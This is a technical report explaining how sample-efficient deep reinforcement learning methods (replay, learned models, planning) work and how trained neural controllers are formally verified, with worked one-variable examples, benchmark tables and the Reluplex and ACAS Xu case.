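# Sample-efficient deep reinforcement learning and formal verification for safe control

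## Why combine fast learning with proof

Deep reinforcement learning trains a controller for a machine by trial and error. A neural network picks actions, the machine carries them out, and an algorithm uses the resulting numerical score to adjust the network so that later scores rise. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, not only in the cases tested. Engineers developed it for circuits and software, and later applied it to controllers that had no learned part. Researchers who combine the two fields want machines that learn a task from little experience and are proven to avoid certain failures.

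### The loop between controller and system

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. In CartPole, a standard test problem in which a cart must move left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. An *action* is what the controller does to the system, which in CartPole is a push on the cart. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The *policy*, or controller, is the function that maps the observed state to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network with many layers.

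The policy and the system form a loop. The policy reads the state and outputs an action, the system's dynamics determine the next state from both, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that control theorists describe the same loop, but call the system the plant and minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards.

A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, such as 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The learner tries to maximise the sum of rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a faster route to the same goal scores higher. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the pole falls or time runs out.

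At the start, the network's parameters are random and the learner has no information about what its actions do, so it has to explore. The crudest method is to take a random action every so often and record the result. A learner is more *sample-efficient* if it needs fewer interactions with the real system or a simulator to reach a given performance.

### An example with one number

A system whose state is a single number x is enough to show most of the ideas that matter here. At each step,

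next x = 1.1x + u + w

where u is the control that the policy chooses and w is an unknown disturbance of size at most ε. The requirement is that x stay between −1 and 1. One can think of x as the lean of a balanced pole: the further it leans, the faster it falls. The disturbance can stand for gusts of wind. It can also stand for ignorance: if an engineer has estimated the dynamics from data, and the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, then w covers the gap between the estimate and the truth.

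Without control, x leaves the range. Suppose that u is always 0, that there is no disturbance, and that x starts at 0.5. Each step multiplies x by 1.1, giving 0.55, 0.605, 0.666 and so on, and on the eighth step x reaches 1.07. Starting at exactly 0 does not help once there is a disturbance. If w equals ε at every step, then after n steps

x = ε(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹) = 10ε(1.1ⁿ − 1)

which grows without limit. With ε = 0.05 it passes 1 on step 12, and with ε = 0.001 on step 49. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, so the policy has to act.

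### What a proof is, and what a failed proof means

A *specification* is a precise statement of what must or must never happen. In the example, the specification is that x stays between −1 and 1 at every step, from every permitted starting state and under every sequence of disturbances no larger than ε. Specifications can be much more complex. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. Temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", expresses all of these requirements in one short formula.

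A verifier is a program that takes a policy, a description of the dynamics and a specification, and tries to prove that the specification holds. If the proof fails, the verifier may return a *counterexample*, which is a state or trajectory on which the specification fails or may fail. For example, the trajectory from 0.5 to 1.07 is a counterexample for the policy "always set u to 0". Some tools only search for counterexamples, which is called falsification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that the specification holds.

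A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, under its stated assumptions. It may still reject a safe one. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a controller that passes its check is safe under the actual dynamics, but one that fails may also be safe. This is because the verifier computes a simpler and somewhat larger set of states than the system can actually reach. No algorithm can compute the exact set for sufficiently general systems. If the larger set extends past the safety limit of 1, the proof fails, even if no real trajectory crosses that limit.

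The time span a specification covers also matters. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates questions about a single decision (does the network ever choose "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, whatever the sensor noise?) from questions about whole trajectories (does the robot ever hit anything?). Tools for single decisions are more mature, but a policy can pass at every step and still fail as errors accumulate. A state can also satisfy the requirement when no available action can prevent a later violation. Suppose the motor in the example could push by at most 0.08. From x = 0.9, with no disturbance, the best it can do is 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.91, then 0.921, and after eight steps x is out of range. Similarly, a car may not have hit an obstacle yet but be going too fast to stop before it does.

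### What each half lacks

According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), ordinary deep reinforcement learning can need millions of interactions, which is acceptable in a fast simulator but prohibitive on a physical machine. A full simulation of a particle accelerator may take seconds per step, and even at one second per step, a million steps take eleven and a half days. On the accelerator itself, every step uses scarce beam time. Deep reinforcement learning needs so many interactions partly because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the network starts with no knowledge and training has to change its parameters in small steps to converge well.

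Better algorithms have greatly reduced the data needed to learn some tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one system that learned assembly and cable routing on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, and another that taught a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in an hour. The danger of collecting data has fallen more slowly, and the survey concludes that safe exploration still requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

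A high score for the finished policy proves nothing about its worst case. A designer can add a penalty for unsafe events or limit how many to expect on average, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that meeting a constraint in expectation does not guarantee meeting it in every state the machine encounters. A policy that crashes once in ten thousand episodes can easily satisfy an average limit. Statistical tests can bound the failure rate with stated confidence, but they do not provide that guarantee either. Part of the difficulty, according to Marzari and colleagues, is that the policy's actions determine which states it encounters, so a small early error can lead it to states the tests did not cover.

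Proof, by contrast, can establish which actions are safe but not which are useful. At x = 0 with ε = 0.05, every u between −0.95 and 0.95 keeps the next state in range, and the specification doesn't rank them. Similarly, a car that stays parked in a garage satisfies a requirement never to collide, but it doesn't take anyone anywhere. The controller therefore needs another method, such as learning, to choose useful actions from the safe ones.

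A proof about behaviour over time also needs a model of the system's dynamics. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems wear, meet disturbances and change. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software), Fulton and Platzer stress that the resulting guarantee lasts only as long as the model is accurate. An engineer can write down the equations for a simple car on a straight road. That is much harder for a robot hand or a walking machine, and data may be the only practical source of a model.

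### How the halves could help each other

The most direct link is that a proof can use a model learned from data. Many sample-efficient learners already fit a function to recorded transitions to predict the next state, then practise on its predictions instead of on the real machine. A verifier could use the same function if its error can be bounded. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) takes this approach. Its method trains a network on transitions from random actions, then keeps retraining it on data from the latest policy. The training loss gives more weight to errors in the parts of the state that matter most for safety.

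Proofs, in turn, can keep exploration safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps every model of the dynamics that still fits the data and executes only a policy that is safe under all of them. A planner uses one of these models to look for a route to states where an observation would be informative. In the one-number example, suppose the data show only that the true factor, 1.1, lies between 1.0 and 1.3. At x = 0.5, the learner must then choose a u that is safe whether the undisturbed next state would be 0.5 or 0.65. As observations narrow the interval, the learner can take bolder actions.

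Failed proofs can direct further training. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Zhu and others that approximates a trained network with a simple program, checks the program, and refines it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Some verifiers map whole regions of state space where the policy chooses bad actions, and Marzari and colleagues suggest using these maps to decide where to collect data and retrain. But retraining changes the whole network and can break behaviour that used to be safe. The action at fault may also come many steps before the violation. Kresse and colleagues therefore avoid retraining. They search backwards from the failure for an earlier point where a different action would have prevented it, and patch the controller only there.

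### Learning a task is not learning the dynamics

Fast learning and proof do not fit together neatly, because a learner that masters a task quickly does not generally end up with an accurate model of the system. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer identifying a system runs experiments that cover all its states and actions, whereas an efficient learner saves samples by concentrating its data along the paths that lead to the goal. In their CartPole experiments, a model trained on data from such a learner's own runs predicted poorly on a grid of states that covered the whole space.

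They also found no clear relation between a model's accuracy over the full state space and the reward its controller achieved, across 1,000 CartPole models and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they altered only the last layer of one CartPole model, the controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's predictive score on its test data slightly improved. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to fix this mismatch.

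MuZero, a stronger learning algorithm, shows a similar pattern. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on CartPole, a lunar-landing task and the video game Breakout. The models' predictions grew worse the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the data. The agents still performed well because MuZero's search is biased towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. This evidence about dynamics is indirect, since MuZero's model predicts rewards and values and is not trained to reproduce the next state.

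A proof cannot be limited to familiar states in this way unless it also shows that the system stays in them. In the one-number example, suppose the true dynamics contain an unknown extra term, 0.3x³. A good policy holds x near 0. At x = 0.1 the extra term is 0.0003, which a little sensor noise would hide, so the data support a small ε. At x = 0.9 the term is about 0.22, so a proof that relied on the small ε there would not apply to the real system, even though the policy could be excellent.

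The solution is to track where the model can be trusted and keep the system inside that region. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on CartPole by comparing the learned model with the real simulator under 32 random actions at each point of a grid. In each of the first five rounds of training, the region that the method marked as sufficiently certain lay inside the region where the model was accurate. The marked region grew as data came in, but it was considerably smaller than it needed to be. The result is encouraging, though CartPole is a toy problem with four state variables. It also helps if the system stays fixed, since a model fitted narrowly to one task's data is tolerable until the environment changes, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes.

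This report begins with the learner, because the methods that learn from few interactions also produce the models that a proof might use. It then covers the verifier, first with known dynamics, and then how much data it takes to replace them with a learned model and a defensible ε. Shields, which replace unsafe actions during learning, build on both. Certificates extend safety from a fixed number of steps to all time, and training loops then use failed proofs to improve the controller. The remaining sections cover the fallback controllers and monitors that guard a machine in service, the gaps that a proof about a model leaves open, plans to apply such methods to powerful AI systems, and the strength of the evidence.

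## How deep reinforcement learning learns from few interactions

A learner trains on *transitions*, each of which records a state, the action that followed, the reward and the next state. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second produces 180,000 transitions in an hour. Sample-efficient methods train on each transition many times, and many also use the transitions to fit a model of the system.

### Reusing old experience

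Some popular algorithms do neither. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for example, collects data with the current policy, improves the policy and then discards the data. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for training legged robots, because it works well with simulators that run large numbers of robots in parallel. The paper adds that PPO's need for fresh data rules it out for continued learning on real hardware.

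*Off-policy* methods keep every transition in a *replay buffer*, which often holds the last million, and train on random batches of a few hundred. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often makes learning about ten times more sample-efficient. The methods train a network called the *critic* to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Old transitions stay useful for training the critic because how the system responds to a in s doesn't depend on which policy chose a.

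For each transition in the batch, the learner computes a target y and reduces the critic's squared distance from it:

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − y)²

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Q̄ is the *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, so that each update does not immediately shift its own target. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and Q̄(s′, a′) is 40. Then y is 40.6, and if the critic's estimate is 38, the update raises it. Over many updates, information about distant rewards spreads backwards through the states that lead to them. Training also adjusts the policy network, or actor, so that its actions have higher Q. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm on real robots, works this way and adds a bonus for varied actions.

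### More updates, and why they can backfire

The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of critic updates per new transition. If a robot takes 250 steps and the critic then makes 5,000 updates, the ratio is 20. A higher ratio replaces experience with computation, which is worthwhile when the experience comes from a physical machine.

Making more updates per observation helps only up to a point, because the critic's errors do not average out. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 10, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 11.5. The policy shifts towards the action with that estimate, and the overestimate enters the targets for earlier states. Trying the action on the real system would correct the error, but at a ratio of 20 updates per observation, the error can spread through many updates before that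 happens.

In one experiment, As and colleagues trained a policy for a race car in one simulator and continued its training in another with slightly different dynamics. With ordinary SAC, the critic's overestimates spread as the car's performance collapsed. The policy had moved towards actions the critic overrated, and these led to states with little data, where the critic's estimates were even less accurate.

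The most common remedy is to train several critics and use their lowest estimate in the target, so an action scores well only if all the critics give it a high estimate. REDQ (2021) used an ensemble of critics to run at an update-to-data ratio of 20. Normalisation keeps the signals inside a network within a fixed range, which limits extreme estimates for unfamiliar inputs. SimBaV2 (2025) also limits the size of the network's weights. With such safeguards, larger critics help. The BRO algorithm combines a large critic with regularisation (penalties and other limits that discourage overfitting) and periodically resets its networks.

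Resets address another problem, the tendency to overfit to the earliest and worst data. DR.Q, from Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, handles it through the choice of which transitions to replay. In simplified form, the probability of drawing the transition that is i steps old is proportional to

|δ|^0.4 × 0.9999^i

where δ is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target. Large surprises therefore come up more often, and old ones fade. A transition loses about 63% of its weight after 10,000 steps, and after about 23,000 steps the weight reaches a floor of a tenth. DR.Q gets by with a ratio of 1.

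### Learning a model of the system

Replay can only repeat what happened. A learned model of the dynamics also predicts what would happen after actions that nobody tried. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, showed how much data this can save. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe its loop:

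1. Apply random controls to the system and record the transitions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction, to the changes in state.
3. Predict the distribution of states over the whole task under the current policy, one step after another, and compute the expected cost.
4. Follow the gradient of that cost to improve the policy, with no further contact with the system, until it stops improving.
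5. Run the new policy, add its data and return to step 2.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a physical cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. In a later comparison on the same kind of task, *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) reported about 16 seconds, or four attempts, for PILCO and 20 seconds for its own method, Black-DROPS.

The variance in step 2 matters because many different functions fit a handful of transitions. Deisenroth and colleagues explain that if the learner picks just one, long predictions soon leave the range of the data and become essentially arbitrary, but are still assigned full confidence. PILCO instead averages over all the plausible functions. But it has to approximate each predicted distribution by a bell curve, and one of its two ways of doing so can make the predictions look more certain than they are.

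Gaussian processes do not scale to large datasets. A standard one inverts a matrix with a row for every recorded transition, so the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of transitions. This is manageable for 17.5 seconds of data from a cart but infeasible for a million transitions from a humanoid robot. Later methods therefore use neural networks, and they differ widely in how they use the learned model.

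**Imagined rollouts.** The Dreamer algorithms learn to compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and train a model to predict the next latent state and the reward. They then train the policy on trajectories that the model generates. DayDreamer used this method on the physical four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk in an hour. Its successor, DreamerV3 (2023), is a general-purpose version, and the section on shields discusses RECREG, a variant of DreamerV3 designed for safety. Performance depends on the domain. In Acharjee and Ravindran's comparison (*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, 2026), DreamerV3 had the best normalised score on Atari video games, 1.00 against 0.94 for their own method. On the hardest simulated walking tasks, it learns almost nothing in a million steps, as the scores below show.

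**Planning at every step.** TD-MPC2 (2024) uses its model while it acts. Before each action, it samples many candidate action sequences and gives each one the score

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹R(zₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γᴺQ(zₙ, π(zₙ))

where n = N is the number of steps it looks ahead, z₀ is the present latent state, and the model predicts the later ones. R is the predicted reward, and the last term is the critic's estimate for everything after the plan, with the policy π choosing the actions. The planner samples new candidates around the best ones, repeats this several times, executes only the first action of the result and starts again at the next step.

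TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. Prediction errors accumulate over longer plans, but Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that good long plans would be hard to find even with a perfect model. In their example, each state in a chain has ten actions, of which one leads forward and nine lead to a dead end. A thousand random action sequences have a 63% chance of including the right one over three steps, but only a one in ten million chance over ten steps.

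MR.Q (2025) uses prediction to train an encoder, not to plan. The encoder turns a state and action into a list of numbers from which a linear formula can predict the reward and the encoding of the next state. The critic and the policy then use these encodings instead of the raw observations. Acharjee and Ravindran, who use a similar method, prove that with a linear critic, the error in value is bounded by the errors in the predicted reward and dynamics, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so a reward error of 0.01 at every step can add up to a value error of 1.

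DR.Q builds on MR.Q. Lyu and colleagues prove that bringing the predicted and actual encodings of the next state closer does not necessarily make one more informative about the other. They therefore add a second training objective, which requires each prediction to match its own next state better than it matches those of the other 255 transitions in the batch.

Chang and colleagues tested whether planning would also improve MR.Q. When they added TD-MPC2's planner, MR.Q's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.84 to 0.65, even though its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. As in Lambert and colleagues' CartPole experiments, the model's accuracy did not determine performance. The planner chose different actions from the policy that the critic was evaluating, and the critic's overestimates grew. When Chang and colleagues used the lowest estimate from ten critics, MR.Q with the planner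 beat plain MR.Q on three of four benchmarks.

### What the best learners achieve in simulation

Lyu and colleagues tested DR.Q on 73 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Most of the tasks come from two benchmarks. The DeepMind Control Suite ranges from a simple pendulum to a dog with 38 controls, and HumanoidBench simulates a commercial humanoid robot with or without dexterous hands. On these benchmarks, each learner made 500,000 decisions, and the simulator applied each decision twice, for a total of a million environment steps. At 50 decisions a second, that would be just under three hours of motion.

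| Method | Control Suite, 21 easier tasks | Control Suite, 7 hard tasks | HumanoidBench without hands, 14 tasks | HumanoidBench with hands, 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR.Q | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.534 |
| FoG | 0.873 | 0.787 | 0.802 | 0.336 |
| SimBaV2 | 0.874 | 0.729 | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| MR.Q | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.604 | 0.385 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.889 | 0.465 | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.714 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

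The maximum score on the Control Suite is 1. On HumanoidBench, random actions score 0 and the threshold for success is 1. FoG is a 2025 method that gradually forgets old data and enlarges its network during training. Lyu and colleagues took many of the baseline figures from earlier papers, and some of those figures are based on only three training runs.

The leading methods now perform similarly on the easier tasks, and all of them still struggle with the humanoid with hands. DR.Q averaged 129 points at making this humanoid run, where 700 counts as success. SimBaV2 was slightly ahead on a third benchmark, five classic locomotion tasks. When the learners had only camera images, none learned within a million steps to make the humanoid run.

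In *Efficient TDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) built a planning method, EfficientTDMPC, on BMPC, a descendant of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to imitate the planner. They trained four dynamics models instead of one, extended the plan from three steps to six, and scored each plan by its average value when cut off after one step, two steps and so on. A plan then has to look good along its whole length and under all four models. Only on tasks where a fall can end the episode early, the learner also subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the estimates when it revises the planned actions that its policy imitates.

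EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average score on 42 tasks with 57% fewer steps. Over the first half of training, it was also ahead of every other method compared, including DR.Q and SimBaV2. The ranking is a little uncertain because there were four runs per task and DR.Q's published results lacked four of the HumanoidBench tasks. Training took about 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions on one data-centre graphics processor, almost the same as BMPC.

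### Learning on physical robots

Before deep networks arrived, model-based policy search trained robot arms in a handful of trials, according to *Mulligan* (2026). One of the best-known deep reinforcement learning results is from Smith and colleagues, who taught a four-legged robot to walk forward in 20 minutes without a learned model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) recounts. SERL, which learned assembly and cable routing in 25 to 50 minutes, is also a replay method. *Physical AI* attributes such speeds partly to the setup around the learner, such as automatic rewards and routines that put the parts back after each attempt.

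These times depend on the training conditions. *Mulligan* points out that SERL and a similar system called CQN learned in minutes from a narrow range of starting positions. HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL, begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person steps in during training. *WorldSample* (2026) still describes the burden of physical trial and error as the basic bottleneck for robots that handle objects. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* achieves its speed by training thousands of simulated robots at once with PPO, which uses an enormous number of transitions.

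As and colleagues provide the most systematic recent evidence, from more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. Each run began with a policy trained in simulation, because learning from scratch on hardware is slow and unsafe. The arm's initial policy found a cube on the table but often failed to grasp and lift it, because the simulated contact forces and camera images were slightly inaccurate. After about ten minutes of practice, including resets, it succeeded almost every time.

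With ordinary settings, where the policy changed after every critic update, none of the three robots improved. Changing the policy only after every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps, gave the critic time to adapt to the real dynamics. Keeping data from earlier runs also helped. People still reset the robots and kept them safe throughout.

### What the verifier receives

These methods produce networks that nobody designed for formal verification. Their size is the most obvious obstacle to verifying them, but probably not the worst. DR.Q's controller needs only the state encoder and the policy network when it runs, since the critics are used only in training. The encoder has hidden layers of 750 units and outputs 512 numbers, and the policy has hidden layers of 512 units. That is large for the verification methods in the next section, but a designer can train a smaller policy and measure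 how much reward is lost.

Weights that change after every batch complicate verification only while learning continues. A proof covers one set of weights, and a run of 500,000 decisions with an update after nearly every one produces almost half a million sets. An engineer can freeze the network and verify the final version, but the network can no longer adapt. Safety during training then has to come from something that does not depend on the policy's weights, such as a shield.

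Planning inside the controller is much harder to verify. EfficientTDMPC normally scores 512 candidate sequences in each of six rounds before it acts. With six steps per sequence and four models, one action requires about 74,000 predictions, along with random sampling and repeated selection of the best candidates. A verifier would have to account for all of that at every step of a trajectory. The practical alternative is to discard the planner and verify the policy network alone. The effect on performance varies by task. When Chang and colleagues removed the planner from TD-MPC2, its score fell by 273 points out of 1,000 on a humanoid walking task but rose by 349 on a task where a dog has to stand.

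Latent states complicate verification of the controller less than verification of the learned model. The encoder and policy together map an observation to an action, so a verifier with separate equations for the dynamics can treat them as one network. But if the learned model has to supply the dynamics, the specification and the model use different variables. For example, the specification may require a pole to lean by less than 12 degrees, while the model predicts 512 numbers, none of which is an angle. The encoder may even give nearly the same numbers to a safe state and an unsafe one if the difference does not affect later rewards.

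Training also does little to make the model accurate in rare states, because the loss is averaged over the replay buffer. An error of 0.5 on one transition in a thousand adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of 0.016 on all of them, although only the larger error could carry the system past a safety limit. A replay scheme that gradually reduces the weight of old data also makes the early crashes count less.

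In the TD-MPC family, the reward and value networks can hide the model's mistakes. They train on the latent states that the model predicts, but their targets come from the real trajectory. Evers and colleagues note that these networks learn to compensate for large model errors. The predicted reward can therefore be accurate even when the predicted state is wrong.

A search through such a model tends to select plans whose scores the model overestimates. Evers and colleagues planned from 512 recorded states on each of four tasks, using one dynamics model and one value network, and then replayed the chosen actions in the simulator. The plans scored far lower there than the model had predicted, and often lower than the action the policy would have taken without planning. Averaging over several networks narrowed the gap but did not provide the error bound ε required for a proof.

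## How a neural controller is verified

A verifier treats a trained network with fixed weights as a known mathematical function. Verifying a single decision requires different methods from verifying a whole trajectory.

Answering the one-step question requires only the network, a region of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. In the robot example from Marzari and colleagues, the region is a small box around the sensor readings for an obstacle directly ahead, with sides as wide as the sensor noise. The network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the property holds if, for every reading in the box, left or right outscores forward. This check doesn't require a model of how the robot moves, so it is much easier to automate. Only three methods in the survey's table handle whole trajectories. Two give probabilistic guarantees, and the third relies on a Lyapunov function,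 a type of certificate explained in a later section.

The one-number system from the first section can show how both questions work. Without a disturbance (ε = 0), its dynamics are next x = 1.1x + u, and x must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the controller is this small network:

u = −0.5 max(x, 0) + 0.5 max(−x, 0)

The function max(z, 0) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU is *active* when it passes z on unchanged and *inactive* when it outputs 0. For positive x only the left-hand ReLU is active, and for negative x only the right-hand one. In both cases u = −0.5x, so the next x is 0.6x, and every state between −1 and 1 moves to one between −0.6 and 0.6. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of ReLUs by eye, so verifiers need a general method.

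### Exact search

For any fixed set of active ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, an efficient method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can determine whether a violation exists. Exact methods therefore work through the possible sets of active ReLUs. In the example, a violation at the upper limit would be an x in the permitted range with 1.1x + u > 1. If x is positive, this becomes 0.6x > 1, so x would have to exceed 1.67, which is out of range. If x is negative, 0.6x is also negative and cannot exceed 1. The upper limit is therefore never violated, and the same argument covers the lower limit.

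With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs the ReLUs whose input and output don't match. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. Splits also narrow the possible values of other neurons, and splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The verifier Marabou extends this algorithm. Other exact tools use mixed-integer programming, with a variable for each ReLU that must be 0 or 1.

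No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true, and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. If the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the network computes

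y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up y over all the clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether any input makes the total equal the number of clauses. A few extra ReLUs force the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on 3-SAT, and so on every problem in the class NP. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy by contrast, since it takes only one run of the network.

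This result concerns the worst case, and many instances are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The verifiers Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 100.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. They trained 45 networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn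 to either side. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points.

The researchers wrote ten properties. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested in a total of just under eight hours. A property about distant, slower intruders took more than four and a half days, and Reluplex timed out on four of the 45 networks. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a fault already seen in simulation. A further property failed on 35 networks because it did not allow for their tendency to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

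These properties have since become a standard test with 186 instances, each pairing a network with a property. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved every instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Faster hardware helped, but the approach had also changed. The best tools now compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

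### Computing bounds

The simplest approach, *interval bound propagation*, carries a range of values through each operation in turn. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The term 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1, so adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1.6 and 1.6. The proof fails, although the true range is −0.6 to 0.6.

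The bound is correct but loose because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. To reach 1.6, x would have to be 1 in the term 1.1x and −1 inside the network. Splitting the input range limits this mismatch. With four equal pieces, the bounds are:

| x | 1.1x | u | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −1.1 to −0.55 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.85 to −0.05 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.55 to 0 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.55 to 0.25 |
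| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.55 | −0.25 to 0 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.55 to 1.1 | −0.5 to −0.25 | 0.05 to 0.85 |

Every range in the last column lies between −1 and 1, which proves the requirement. Splitting only at zero would not be enough. For x between 0 and 1, 1.1x lies between 0 and 1.1 and u lies between −0.5 and 0, so the upper bound on their sum is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. The bound is too high because the calculation still combines the value of 1.1x at x = 1 with the value of u at x = 0.

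*Linear relaxation* avoids this by keeping x as a symbol for as long as possible. When x is between 0 and 1, the left-hand ReLU is always active and the right-hand one is always inactive, so the verifier can replace them with x and 0. The next state is then 1.1x − 0.5x = 0.6x, which lies between 0 and 0.6. The negative half works the same way, so one split at zero now completes the proof.

When a ReLU may be either active or inactive, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

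αx ≤ max(x, 0) ≤ (x + 1)/2

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Combining this with the matching bounds on max(−x, 0) gives

next x ≤ (0.85 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.1 − 0.5α. The proof fails with α = 0, which gives a bound of 1.1, but α = 1 gives the exact answer, 0.6, without any split. The bound is rarely exact for deeper networks, but the choice of slopes still affects how tight it is. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, whose "alpha" refers to these slopes, adjusts them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

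### Branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers use *branch-and-bound*, which combines bounds with splitting. The verifier usually begins with a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. The proof is complete once the bounds prove the property on every remaining part. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially.

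Splitting the inputs works well when there are few, as in many control problems. It is infeasible for an image with 3,072 pixel values, since cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. Verifiers for image networks split on neurons instead, assuming a particular ReLU is active in one branch and inactive in the other. Alpha-beta-CROWN builds these assumptions into its linear bounds and runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

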